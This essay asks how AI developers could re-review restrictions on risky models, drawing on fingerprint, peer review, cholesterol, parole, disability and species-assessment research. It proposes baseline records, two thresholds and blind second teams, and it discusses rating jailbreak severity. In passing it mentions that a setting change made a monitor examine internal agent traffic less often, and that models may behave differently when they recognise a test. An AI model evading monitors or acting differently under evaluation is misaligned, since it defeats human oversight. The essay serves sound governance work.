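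Averaging several reviewers' scores should reduce the effect of personal opinion. With three independent reviewers on each committee, the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of about 0.75, since 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. The paper treats this as consistent with its model, but it compares 0.55 with 0.50, the expected correlation between two single reviewers. One possible explanation for the lower-than-expected correlation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other. If so, adding a fourth person to a panel would help less than the arithmetic suggests, and asking a separate panel would give a better estimate of the error.

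Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with citations. They found no significant correlation between a paper's score and its later citations among accepted papers, though they did find one among rejected papers. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this narrow range may partly explain the lack of correlation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Still, comparing scores with citations gives some evidence of whether the reviews were right, which repeating the reviews cannot do. Cortes and Lawrence point out that "Consistency does not imply correctness", since two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references.

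### Cholesterol tests and false alarms

In the peer-review and fingerprint studies, the cases could not change. Monitoring cholesterol is harder because a patient's level drifts and each test also contains error. Guidelines in the 2000s recommended anything from one to three tests a year for patients on cholesterol-lowering drugs, without explaining the basis for those intervals.

*Monitoring Cholesterol Levels*, by Glasziou, Irwig and colleagues, used a trial of 9,014 heart patients in Australia and New Zealand to compare the yearly drift in patients' cholesterol with the error in a single test. Before treatment began, 409 patients had two tests four weeks apart, which showed that a single test had a standard deviation of about 0.40 mmol/L (millimoles per litre), or 7% of the average level. Once patients were on the drug, their cholesterol rose by about 0.03 mmol/L a year on average, so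 the error in one test was about 13 times the average yearly drift. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of about 2% a year, but the data in its main text work out at well under 1%.)

Some patients drift faster than average, and the purpose of monitoring is to find them. Suppose a patient's true level is 4.5 mmol/L after treatment starts, and the doctor wants to keep it below 5.0. The paper estimates what one test would show after different intervals:

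| Time since the level settled | Patients truly above 5.0 | Patients above 5.0 whom the test detects | Patients below 5.0 whom the test puts above it | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 0.9% | 14% | 16 |
| 3 years | 13% | 8.9% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 5 years | 21% | 15% | 13% | About 1 |

The false-alarm rate barely changes over the five years. Alarms become more believable because more patients have truly risen above 5.0, which is the effect of c, the share of cases truly changed, in the earlier formula. The test after one year gives unreliable alarms and also misses about two in five of the patients who are truly above 5.0.

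Glasziou and colleagues suggest testing every three to five years for patients who keep taking their medicine, and repeating a high result within a few weeks. The second suggestion applies to AI better than the first. Open models have been catching up with closed ones on hacking in four to seven months, so a five-year interval would be far too long for a restricted model. But the developer could repeat a test soon after a surprising result, before the model's circumstances have had much time to change, to find out how much of the surprise was due to error.

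Patients who stop taking their medicine are an important exception, because their cholesterol may rise quickly. Glasziou and colleagues suggest identifying them by checking prescription records or asking tactfully, rather than relying on frequent blood tests. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers is a reason for AI developers to check just as directly that a filter is on and working.

### Whether newer scores predict harm better

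A cholesterol test can detect a real change without showing that the change matters. Research on people under criminal supervision can test whether a change matters, because officers score each person's risk repeatedly and researchers can later see who reoffended.

*Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism* (Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) examined 68,667 assessments that case managers made of 3,421 people on parole in New Zealand, about 20 per person. Adding newer scores to the first one improved predictions of reoffending. The latest score also predicted reoffending better than the average of the earlier ones.

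The comparison with the average is more informative. If people's risk never changed and their scores differed only through random error, an average of many scores would predict better than any single score, because the errors would partly cancel. The latest score predicted better than the average, which suggests that either the person's risk had changed or the case manager had learned more about them.

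Babchishin and Hanson (2020), in *Monitoring changes in risk of reoffending*, found less of a difference between the two methods. In their study of 632 men convicted of sexual offences, the best predictors of reoffending were the latest score or a rolling average. One would expect this if the scores contained both real change and a good deal of error, because the latest score captures change quickly and averaging reduces the error.

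*Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, by Lee, Babchishin and colleagues, shows how much updating the scores helped predict reoffending. Their larger sample included 4,221 men on community supervision in British Columbia. Officers used the ACUTE-2007 scale for things that can change within days, such as drug use or access to potential victims, and the STABLE-2007 scale for slower-moving traits such as impulsivity. The figures below are the chance that, of two men, the one with the higher score would reoffend first, where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

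| Scale and outcome | First score only | Score updated every 180 days | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACUTE, sexual offence | 0.626 | 0.652 | 0.671 |
| ACUTE, violent offence | 0.634 | 0.635 | 0.666 |
| ACUTE, any offence or breach of conditions | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.708 |
| STABLE, sexual offence | 0.686 | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| STABLE, violent offence | 0.647 | 0.652 | 0.657 |
| STABLE, any offence or breach of conditions | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.696 |

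The improvements are real but small, and the first scores remained useful throughout. The 180-day column is especially relevant to AI reviews, many of which are scheduled at similar intervals. Updating the fast-changing scale every 180 days was too infrequent, achieving almost none of the possible improvement for violent offences or for offences in general. Updating the slow-changing scale brought little improvement at any frequency. Lee and colleagues recommend updating the ACUTE score at every meeting, or at least every 30 days, and found support for updating the STABLE score every six months.

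For a restricted AI model, the obvious fast-changing factors are the state of its safeguards, the list of users and any newly published bypass. The model's ability with a fixed set of tools changes much more slowly, if at all. A single six-monthly review would check all of these equally often for no good reason.

Reassessment does not always help, though. For *Does Reassessment of Risk Improve Predictions?*, Viljoen, Gray and colleagues assessed 156 young people on probation around Vancouver every three months for a year. They tested three reasons why a later assessment might be better: the first one might go out of date, the person might change, or the assessor might get to know the person. They found that predictions from the first assessments did not get worse over time, changes in a young person's score did not predict changes in offending, and later assessments were no more accurate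 than early ones.

The sample was much smaller than those in New Zealand and British Columbia, so an improvement of two or three hundredths could easily have gone undetected. Viljoen and colleagues also suggest that the young people may have changed little in such a short time, or that the tools could not detect the changes. Their raters were trained research assistants, whereas the officers in the larger studies dealt with their clients routinely and may have heard about a lost job or a relapse. In the larger studies, however, a worried officer may have both given a higher score and watched more closely for breaches, which would make the latest score look more predictive than it is. This is less of a concern for violent offences, for which the latest ACUTE score also did better.

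Overall, the evidence favours reassessing people, especially for risk factors that change quickly. But assessors can diligently reassess people for a year and learn nothing useful.

### When the scoring model changes

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a statistical model called RisCanvi since 2009 to help estimate the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. The authorities could reasonably have chosen any of them. Two models picked at random gave the same result for about 91% of the people in a test group, and all 78 gave the same result for nearly 70%. As with fingerprints, the results differed mostly for people near the borderline.

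The models produced similar results, though they gave quite different weights to the same facts. Singh and Castillo constrained each model so that a prisoner's progress, such as further education, could never raise the predicted risk. That guarantee holds only within a single model. Suppose a year of progress would lower a prisoner's score from 12 to 9 on one model and from 15 to 13 on another. If the prison switches from the first model to the second during the year, the file will show a rise from 12 to 13 despite the improvement.

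The same thing can happen to a restricted AI system when evaluators replace their tasks or software, as METR's revision of its time-horizon tests showed. The 91% agreement is reassuring for models far from the limit, but restricted models being considered for release will often be close to it.

Singh and Castillo propose that when risk models disagree about a prisoner, the prisoner should get the lowest score that any model produces. They argue that doubt should favour the person who would suffer from an overestimate. The same argument could support using the highest estimate when deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights, because other people would suffer from an underestimate and nobody could take the weights back. The case for using the highest estimate is weaker when the developer can withdraw access later.

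Catalan prisons are supposed to assess every inmate every six months, but the study also found that most inmates' records have longer gaps. Complete assessments are reliably available only near the end of a sentence, partly because the law requires one before release. Tying the assessment to a decision seems to have worked better than scheduling it every six months.

### America's disability reviews

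The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who cannot work because of a disability. A 1980 law required the agency to review recipients every three years unless their condition was permanent. The Reagan administration began the reviews in March 1981, ahead of schedule, after government auditors estimated that as many as one in five recipients might be ineligible.

Until October 1984, according to the Social Security Administration's *Legal Standard for Determining if Disability Continues* (2022), reviewers considered only whether a person could work at the time of the review, not whether the person's condition had improved since the agency approved disability benefits. Each review was in effect a new first decision, so a recipient whose health had not changed could lose benefits because a different official took a different view, and each further review repeated that risk.

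The number of people the reviews affected is hard to establish. The Loop's *Social Security says I am no longer disabled?* (2017), a local newspaper column, says more than 80,000 people, many with no other income, lost their benefits in two years. The figure appears in a passage about severe mental illness and may cover only people with such illness. Other published totals are many times higher.

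The agency may also have changed its standard. Jonathan Stein, a lawyer who represented claimants at the time, said that officials used the reviews "as a vehicle to actually change rules", according to NOSSCR's *Cutting Social Security Disability Benefits Can Backfire Horribly*. Officials believed that some people with mental impairments ought to be able to do unskilled work. If Stein is right, many terminations reflected a stricter view of who counted as disabled, rather than better health or random error. Stein was an advocate for claimants, but his account fits a system in which reviewers could ignore the earlier decision.

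Some recipients of disability benefits went to court. In *Patti v. Schweiker* (1982), a federal appeals court required evidence of medical improvement before the Social Security Administration could end benefits. Another appeals court later remarked that it was awkward to treat terminations as if they were first applications. The agency stopped all the reviews in April 1984. By then the House of Representatives had passed a reform bill by 410 votes to 1, according to the agency's *Vote Tallies 1984 Disability Amendments*.

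The second section of the U.S. Congress' *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984* (1984) set a new standard for ending benefits. With some exceptions, the agency now needs evidence that the person's medical condition has changed since the last decision in their favour (Mass Legal Services' *Continuing Disability Reviews (CDRs)* (2014)). The law also let people keep receiving payments while they appealed to an administrative law judge, and suspended reviews of people with mental impairments, according to Collins and Erfle's *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984*.

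The new standard distinguishes a change in a person's condition from a different judgement of the same condition. It also makes slow recovery easier to detect, because reviewers compare each case with the last favourable decision rather than the most recent check-up.

Two decades later, *Social Security Disability Programs* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that several factors associated with the standard made the agency's assessments harder. The report was based partly on a survey of the directors of all 55 state-level offices that decide disability claims. Between the 1999 and 2005 fiscal years, reviewers found that on average 2.8% of the people they reviewed had improved medically and could work. About 13,800 people a year left the programmes for this reason, or 1.4% of everyone who left.

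GAO's 2.8% figure could mean that few disabled people recover and the reviews found most of those who had, or that many more had recovered but the reviewers could not prove it. Even if every finding of improvement was wrong, reviewers made that mistake with at most 2.8% of the people they reviewed. The figure does not show how many improvements they missed.

Some of the difficulty comes from the rule itself. A reviewer can't show that a person has improved if the old file doesn't properly describe their original condition. Nor can a reviewer show improvement in someone who wasn't disabled when the agency approved them, so the mistaken approval becomes permanent unless an exception applies. A baseline record for an AI model would serve the same purpose as the old file.

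A developer could adopt a similar rule and loosen a restriction only if there was evidence that something had changed since it was imposed. This would prevent repeated reviews from eventually releasing an unchanged model by chance. But in the scenario where the January test exaggerated the danger of Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, the rule would keep Heron restricted unless it made an exception for strong evidence of an earlier error.

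The rule would work badly for tightening restrictions. Suppose researchers discover that a filter has never worked. The model is no more dangerous than it was at the last review, so a strict requirement to show change would leave it on sale. The 1984 law protected recipients because they were the ones harmed by a mistaken termination. With AI, a mistaken restriction mainly harms would-be users, while a mistaken release can harm people who never used the model. The burden of proof should therefore depend on whether a decision tightens or loosens restrictions, and should be heaviest for an irreversible release.

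### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these lessons come from fields with many cases and some way to check the decisions:

| Field | Amount of evidence | What can check a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 1,800 repeated comparisons | The researchers know where each print came from |
| Peer review | 1,048 papers judged twice | Later citations, which are an imperfect measure |
| Cholesterol | 9,014 patients | More tests, which average out the error |
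| Criminal supervision | 68,667 assessments in the New Zealand study | New offences that the authorities detect |
| Restricted AI models | The 12 decisions in the public record above | Very little while the restriction lasts |

More AI cases will accumulate, but they won't be as independent as patients or papers. A few companies make most of the decisions, often with the same evaluators. One rival's release can change the marginal risk of every restricted model at once, so ten reversals that followed it would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

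Missing outcomes are a more serious problem. If a company withholds a model, nobody sees what the public would have done with it. Prison research has a similar gap because people in prison cannot reoffend outside it, but researchers can follow the many people who are released. Singh and Castillo did this and found that RisCanvi had failed to identify 84% of the people released in 2019 who went on to reoffend. They could not have measured that failure without the later convictions, however many times officials repeated the scores.

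Developers can get some evidence about outcomes from a restricted model's approved users, or from a rival's similar model that is already public. OpenAI had both kinds of evidence for GPT-2. Neither is a close substitute for evidence from releasing the restricted model, because approved users are more trustworthy than the public, and a rival's model may be less reliable or have different safeguards.

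Even after a release, the absence of disasters is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. Suppose a model is either safe, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, or dangerous, with a 1 in 50 chance. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the model is safe and 98% if it is dangerous, so one such year barely helps to tell which it is. A dangerous model would have to be observed for about 150 years, or 150 equally dangerous models for a year each, before the chance of seeing no catastrophe fell below 5%. Parole researchers, by contrast, could count hundreds of new offences within a few years.

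More common harms, such as ordinary cyberattacks, would provide evidence sooner, but someone would still have to trace the attacks to a particular model, and criminals have no reason to say which one they used. The evidence would also be lopsided, because a company may eventually learn that a release was a mistake but can keep a harmless model restricted for years without learning that it is harmless.

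Past error rates are a less reliable guide to future ones in AI review than in fingerprint examination, because people and models can react to decisions and tests. Attackers look for ways around a new safeguard, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The difference from other fields is one of degree, because a paroled person may also learn what an officer wants to hear.

Unlike researchers in the other fields, AI evaluators can copy a model exactly and run the same test thousands of times, each time on a fresh copy with no memory of earlier attempts. Glasziou and colleagues could not test the same patient's cholesterol a thousand times in one morning. Evaluators can therefore measure the random part of a test score more precisely than doctors can measure the error in a cholesterol test.

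The human part of a review is harder to repeat. Ulery and colleagues could mix old prints into a new batch without the examiners knowing, and NeurIPS could hide 882 duplicates among thousands of submissions. Reviewers at an AI company would probably recognise a well-known restricted model even with its name removed, and would remember what they or their colleagues had decided. Their second verdict might match the first only for that reason.

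## How a re-review could separate change from error

Conservation biologists face the same problem as AI reviewers in far more cases. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species into categories of extinction risk. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors had classified 172,620 species by 2025. When they reassess a species, it may move to a safer category because its numbers have grown, or because somebody has found a colony that was there all along. Assessors have routines for telling these two causes apart, and a re-review procedure for restricted AI models could borrow several. Most of the procedure's other parts come from fingerprint research, peer review and medical trials.

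### A record to compare with

The procedure starts on the day of the first decision, when the developer stores a baseline record. A score alone is not enough, because results vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out. The record should contain:

- the weights, the filters and the terms of access on that day
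- every test, with its software, settings, tools and raw results
- the standard, and what the best rival models could do
- the assumptions behind the risk estimate, with the evidence for each
- each reviewer's own verdict, written before any discussion

A review should also give a range. Red List assessors can enter a range of plausible values for an uncertain number, which produces a range of plausible categories. They choose one category based on how much risk they will tolerate, and also report the others. For Heron, the hypothetical hacking model with a limit of 15 break-ins, a January count of 17 has a 95% range of roughly 11 to 23. Because that range extends below the limit, anyone reading it in July would know that "release" had also been a plausible verdict in January.

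A baseline record keeps reviewers from mistaking a gap in the old file for a change in the model, a problem familiar from US disability reviews, though it does not make either assessment more accurate. Storage is cheap, but the file contains working attacks, so it needs nearly as much protection as the model's weights. The developer also has to keep the old model available. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators need continued access to a model after it has been replaced so that they can replicate earlier runs.

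### Old tests beside new ones

The IUCN has kept the same categories and criteria since 2001, while updating its guidance on applying them 16 times. IUCN (2024) explains that people can compare assessments over time only if the system is stable. If the method does change, guidance from the National Red List project recommends back-casting, which means adjusting the earlier classifications using current information. Otherwise, readers could mistake a change in method for a trend.

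AI evaluators can rerun the old model, which is better than adjusting the old result. They should first repeat the January tests under the same conditions, including the same filter and tools. If the score differs from the original by more than about 2.8s, where s is the standard deviation of the random error, something about the test has probably drifted. They should then swap in the current filter and the current tools one at a time, so that each difference has only one likely cause, and run new tests last.

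Reviewers need the new tests as well, because the old ones may have understated the risk both times.

Reviewers can reuse capability tests when the model's weights haven't changed. Even if the questions have leaked onto the internet since the last review, the model can't have memorised them, though it could look them up if it can search the web during the test. Reviewers need new attacks each time they test safeguards, because engineers can block the specific attacks used in the last review and leave the filter just as weak against everything else.

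This approach takes computing time and the tedious work of keeping old software running. For capabilities, the closest public example is METR, which re-estimated 14 models after changing its tasks. For safeguards, the non-profit FAR.AI has applied one set of attacks to four leading models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable bypasses for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest, and notes that developers usually compare a model only with its own predecessor.

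### Naming what changed

Finnish assessors record a reason whenever a species changes category. Laji.fi's *Reasons for change* lists six: a new genuine change, a genuine change since the first assessment, revised criteria, new information, taxonomy and a mistake. The assessors use only the genuine changes to draw conclusions about the state of Finnish nature. A version for AI would also need a code for changes made under outside pressure. The taxonomy code might be worth keeping for cases where a model assumed to be the same turns out to have new weights.

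Codes are easy to abuse, since most companies would rather write "genuine change" than "mistake". Reviewers should therefore also state whether the number of attempts at harm, their success rate or the damage changed, and why. Other people can then check the explanation. If the company credits a better filter, switching back to the old one should return the score to its January level. If the score stays low, the new filter did not cause the drop, and the January score was probably too high by chance.

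This adds a few pages to each review. It mainly prevents wrong explanations, although having to name a route would probably also prevent some reversals that nobody can explain. "Mistake" has to be an acceptable answer, because some reversals correct an earlier error.

### A second team and some unchanged cases

A second team should judge the new evidence without seeing the first team's verdict. This exposes errors of judgement that rerunning a test would miss. In the fingerprint study, a blind second review would have caught most wrongful exclusions.

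Blinding is harder with AI because everyone knows which models are restricted, and the label may sway them. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, describe how people once labelled risky by an institution keep encountering systems that treat the old label as evidence of continuing risk. To limit this effect, the company could reveal the earlier decision only after the second team has estimated the expected harm. It could also give the team the evidence from both dates, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which file describes the greater risk. If the team can't tell, the company has little basis for announcing that the risk has changed.

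Both teams should have to agree to any decision to loosen restrictions. If their errors are independent, a model exactly at the limit then has a 25% chance of release instead of 50%. The rule also lowers the chance of release for safer models, from 84% to 71% at each review when the true risk is one s below the limit. A second team doubles the cost of the judging stage, so a company could use one only for close calls, where reviews are most likely to disagree.

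Someone outside both teams can measure the false reversal rate by adding unchanged cases to the re-review. Each one is an old file with a new date and a fresh run of the same tests. The reviewers know that some of their files are unchanged cases, but not which ones. Any reversal among these cases must come from an error in either the old verdict or the new one.

Finding enough unchanged cases is difficult. If reviewers reverse 3 of 20, the estimated rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from 3% to 38%. With 15 reversals out of 100, the interval is still 9% to 24%. Developers would have to pool their cases, and would need models that the reviewers don't recognise, such as internal versions that never went on sale. Fingerprint researchers and the NeurIPS conference have both run tests with hidden duplicates. No AI developer appears to have published a similar test.

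### Two thresholds

Under a two-threshold rule, the company restricts a model when its estimated risk is above the limit, T, but loosens the restriction only when the estimate falls below a lower limit. The table shows the effect of putting the lower limit one s below T:

| True risk | Chance of lifting per review, one threshold | Chance of lifting per review, two thresholds | Average reviews until lifting, one threshold | Average reviews until lifting, two thresholds |
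|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s above T | 16% | 2% | 6.3 | 44 |
| At T | 50% | 16% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.5s below T | 69% | 31% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1s below T | 84% | 50% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2s below T | 98% | 84% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

For a model exactly at the threshold, the margin cuts the chance of wrongly lifting the restriction from 50% to 16% per review. If the risk then truly falls by half an s, the average wait for the restriction to be lifted is 3.2 reviews instead of 1.4. With a review every six months, the margin adds about 11 months, longer than open models have recently taken to catch up on hacking.

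The margin also makes reviews reverse the decision less often. Suppose a model stays exactly at T and the company can easily restrict it again. With a single threshold, half of all reviews reverse the decision. If the company still tightens at T but loosens only at the lower limit, only 24% do, and the model spends about three quarters of the time restricted. A margin for tightening is less necessary, since the company can undo a mistaken restriction.

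More testing can reduce the delay. If all the error came from the runs, four times as many runs would halve s. A margin equal to this smaller s would still limit the chance of wrongly lifting the restriction to 16% for a model at the threshold, and the average wait for the safer model would fall from 3.2 reviews to 2.0.

For publishing weights, a 16% chance of a false lift at each review is far too high. Over six reviews, the chance of at least one false lift would be 65%. A margin of 2s lowers this to 13%. A margin of 3s lowers it to under 1% but keeps many harmless models private for years. Even a 3s margin offers limited protection against shared bias. If weak elicitation lowers every estimate by 4s, a model whose true risk is 2s above the threshold will still pass 16% of the time.

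### When a review is late or undecided

Under the two-threshold rule, the existing terms stay in place if the estimate falls between the two limits. A late review needs a separate default, and there is a reasonable case for letting the restriction expire. Anyone who wants to keep it would then have to defend it, whereas a restriction that continues automatically can last for years because nobody gets around to reviewing it, especially once the developer has a newer model to sell. Fenwick and colleagues propose time limits on the use of criminal records for a similar reason, but their argument depends on what people are owed and applies only partly to AI systems.

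The case for continuing a restriction after a missed review deadline is that the delay is not evidence of safety, and that a developer eager to release could get its way by being slow. Risk can also look low because the protection is working. In 1996 assessors moved the woylie, a small Australian marsupial, from endangered to a lower risk category. Its population soon fell by 90%, and in 2008 they reclassified it as critically endangered, according to Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025). The woylie reached near threatened only in 2024, after conservationists had stepped in again. Similarly, a restricted model's clean record among approved users could reflect the restriction rather than low risk.

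Whether a restriction should lapse when its review is late depends on the kind of access it limits. Suppose one in ten half-yearly reviews is two months late. If a restriction on server access lapses each time, the model is open about 3% of the time, and the company can close it again. If the restriction is on publishing the weights, there is a 65% chance of at least one lapse in five years, and the first one is permanent. A restriction on weights should therefore continue until somebody decides to end it.

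When a review of restrictions on server access is late, the default should put the burden on whoever controls the timetable. If a developer restricted its own model, the restriction should continue, because the developer can end the delay by finishing the review. If a government imposed the restriction and its officials are late, the restriction should lapse, which gives them a reason to finish. A lapse should loosen the terms by only one step, such as from 50 approved customers to 200.

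When a restriction continues past its review date, the developer should say publicly that the review is overdue and refer the matter to its board. Otherwise, nobody outside the company may notice. Under BGCI's *GTA Reassessment Guidelines* (2026), age alone is enough reason to reassess a tree species once its assessment is more than 5–10 years old. The equivalent period for an AI model would be months.

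### Loosening in steps

Even a careful decision to loosen restrictions may be wrong, so the company should loosen them in small steps and keep the old terms ready to restore. It could approve more users, then open the model to everyone with the filters on, and only later relax the filters. Before each step, it should write down how long the trial will last and what would make it restore the earlier terms.

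OpenAI could still withdraw the wider access it gave to GPT-Rosalind, but it could not have taken back any stage of its GPT-2 release.

A trial without serious misuse is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If 200 customers use a model for six months without serious misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 3 incidents per 100 customers a year, at 95% confidence. With 100,000 customers, that rate would mean 3,000 incidents a year. The trial would reveal common problems, such as a filter that fails in ordinary use, but the main benefit of going slowly is that fewer people have access if the decision was wrong.

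### A common scale for bypasses

A new way round the safeguards is an obvious trigger for an unscheduled review, but reviewing every trivial bypass would waste effort and add chances of error. Anthropic outlined its severity scale on 30 June 2026, the day the export controls on Fable 5 ended, and published a fuller draft in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a very similar framework.

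All three versions score the same four things: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth across kinds of attack, ease of use and discoverability. The Forum's details come from Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*:

| | Anthropic, 30 June | Anthropic, July | Frontier Model Forum, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each part | Low to high | A number, up to 4 for capability gain | 0 to 3 |
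| Overall rating | None yet | Five levels, 0 to 4 | Low to critical |
| How the parts combine | Not specified | Their sum sets a minimum level, which raters can raise but not lower | Separate scores for severity and likelihood, with capability gain limiting the rest |
| Bypass that adds nothing to existing tools | Low capability gain | Level 0, and scoring stops | Capability gain of 0, left to ordinary policies |

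The scale's best feature is the comparison with existing tools, which would have helped officials to judge the Amazon report in June.

Ratings are also hard to compare over time because they measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could, the bypass would have been severe at the time. It would rate zero today, even though the model behaves exactly as before, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A rating should therefore always come with its date and the list of tools the raters used for comparison. Otherwise, someone could read a falling rating as evidence of a better safeguard.

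Adding up the scores, as the July draft does, can hide large differences. A bypass that scores 4 for capability gain and 2, 1 and 1 for the other parts gets the same total as one that scores 2 for everything, but it would worry a bank much more. The draft lets raters raise the level in such cases, and the Forum gives capability gain more influence over the result. The July draft also gives a discoverability score of 0 to a technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret. That score jumps as soon as the technique gets out, so publication should itself trigger a new rating.

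The scores also depend on who gives them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies contest the severity of outsiders' findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Under Anthropic's draft, nobody can lower the final level, but a company could end the process by scoring capability gain as 0. Two raters, one of them independent, should score each bypass separately. How often they agree on a few dozen old reports would show whether the levels are reliable enough to trigger action.

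With that check in place, the scale would be a reasonable trigger for re-reviews of hacking risk. A rating at the bottom levels could wait for the next scheduled review, one at the middle levels could start a targeted review within a month, and one at the top level could justify suspending access before the review. Anthropic has already promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe class. Biology would need its own scale. It is also too early to rely on the Forum's version, which is open for comment until 21 December, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The Forum itself advises waiting until then.

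### Who should decide

Neither developers nor governments should decide alone whether to loosen a restriction. Developers know the most about their models but earn money by selling them. Governments do not have that conflict, but officials get more blame for a disaster than for keeping a useful model restricted, and in June their dealings with Anthropic also involved politics.

A sensible division of authority would let the developer tighten its own restrictions at any time, since delay is dangerous and an unnecessary restriction can be reversed. Loosening them would require an independent panel's agreement. A government could impose an urgent restriction on a hosted model, but the restriction would lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless officials gave the panel reasons for it. The panel would still depend on evidence from the developer, which embedded evaluators could check.

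Charnock and colleagues give an example of what such evaluators can find. During its trial at Anthropic, METR discovered that changing a single setting made the company's systems misclassify traffic from internal AI agents, so the monitor was much less likely to examine it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice this. For a restricted model, embedded evaluators could similarly check whether the filters are on, the customer list is accurate and the baseline record is complete.

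Re-reviewers need access to the restricted model itself. METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved when they investigated the incident at OpenAI, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Under those conditions, reviewers could not repeat an old test. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and explain any refusal. The evaluators should control the text of their report and say whether any redaction affects its conclusions. The paper also mentions contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such contracts would be a poor fit for re-reviews, because the public would see mostly favourable results.

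Embedded evaluators should supply evidence rather than make the decision. They know the history too well to act as the blind second team, and they may have helped fix the safeguards under review. Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern from their workshop, that an organisation should not audit a developer it has previously provided services to. They suggest assigning evaluators at random to reduce conflicts of interest.

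### Heron through two reviews

Suppose Heron's developer follows this procedure. In January it runs its hacking test 16 times and gets an average of 18.0 break-ins out of 50. With 16 runs, s is about 0.8. The limit is still 15, so the company restricts Heron to 60 security firms and decides to loosen the terms only if the average falls below 14.2. It stores the baseline record.

By July its engineers have improved the filter, but in April somebody published a better set of hacking tools. The company tests every combination:

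| Average break-ins in July | January filter | July filter |
|---|---|---|
| January tools | 17.6 | 14.6 |
| July tools | 21.2 | 17.0 |

Repeating the January conditions gives 17.6 break-ins, close enough to the original 18.0 that the test has probably not drifted. The new filter prevents 3.0 break-ins with the old tools and 4.2 with the new ones, and both differences are larger than chance would easily produce (about 2.2). But attackers now have the July tools, so the relevant result is the 17.0 break-ins measured with those tools and the new filter. Both teams vote to keep the restriction and record that two real changes, a better filter and better attack tools, roughly cancelled out.

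A company using only the old tools and a single threshold of 15 would have measured 14.6 and released Heron, and it could truthfully have said that a better filter had lowered the count.

At the second review, the following January, the filter has improved again, and Heron averages 12.4 break-ins with the latest tools. The first team votes to loosen the restrictions. The second team refuses because the tests didn't include a new bypass that a researcher published in December. The evaluators add the bypass and the average rises to 13.7, still below 14.2, so the second team agrees. The company offers Heron to 600 vetted businesses for three months, and will go back to the old terms if the average rises above 15 or a bypass gets a high severity rating.

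Nobody proposes publishing the weights. With the filter off, Heron averages 26 break-ins, and anyone who downloaded it could switch the filter off.

### Speed, staff and secrecy

One fair objection is that this process is too slow. Anthropic has been replacing its Mythos models about every ten weeks, so a three-month review would often end after the model had been replaced. But computers can rerun the tests quickly, and a developer can tighten a restriction first and review it afterwards. Evaluators also have more time with a restricted model than with a new one, because no launch date limits their testing. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

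Still, the full procedure is probably not worth the trouble for a model that its developer will retire within weeks. The developer should keep the record and the test software anyway, because it can use both to assess the successor.

The shortage of reviewers is a more serious problem. Charnock and colleagues warn that few organisations are qualified for embedded work, and that these may have to take staff away from testing new models. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought experts who understand both AI and a field such as biology were especially scarce. Some suggested using skilled general forecasters for part of the work, but it is unclear whether they can judge such technical questions. AI judges are not yet a good substitute, because they often disagreed with researchers about safety proposals.

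A company short of staff should keep the parts that need few people: the baseline record, the old tests, the reasons and the two thresholds. The second team can concentrate on close calls. Unchanged cases can wait until several developers are ready to share the cost.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can check, but some of it is justified because publishing a full baseline record would help attackers. Jackson and colleagues found support for tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the general findings and trusted technical bodies get the details. For a re-review, the public part could include the date, any change in the standard, the size of the score change relative to s, the reason code and whether the two teams agreed.

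When making the first decision, the developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the baseline record, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone later edited the file. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators who had read the record, but they would know that nobody had rewritten it to suit the second decision. None of this reveals how a bypass works, so a developer would find it hard to justify withholding it on security grounds.
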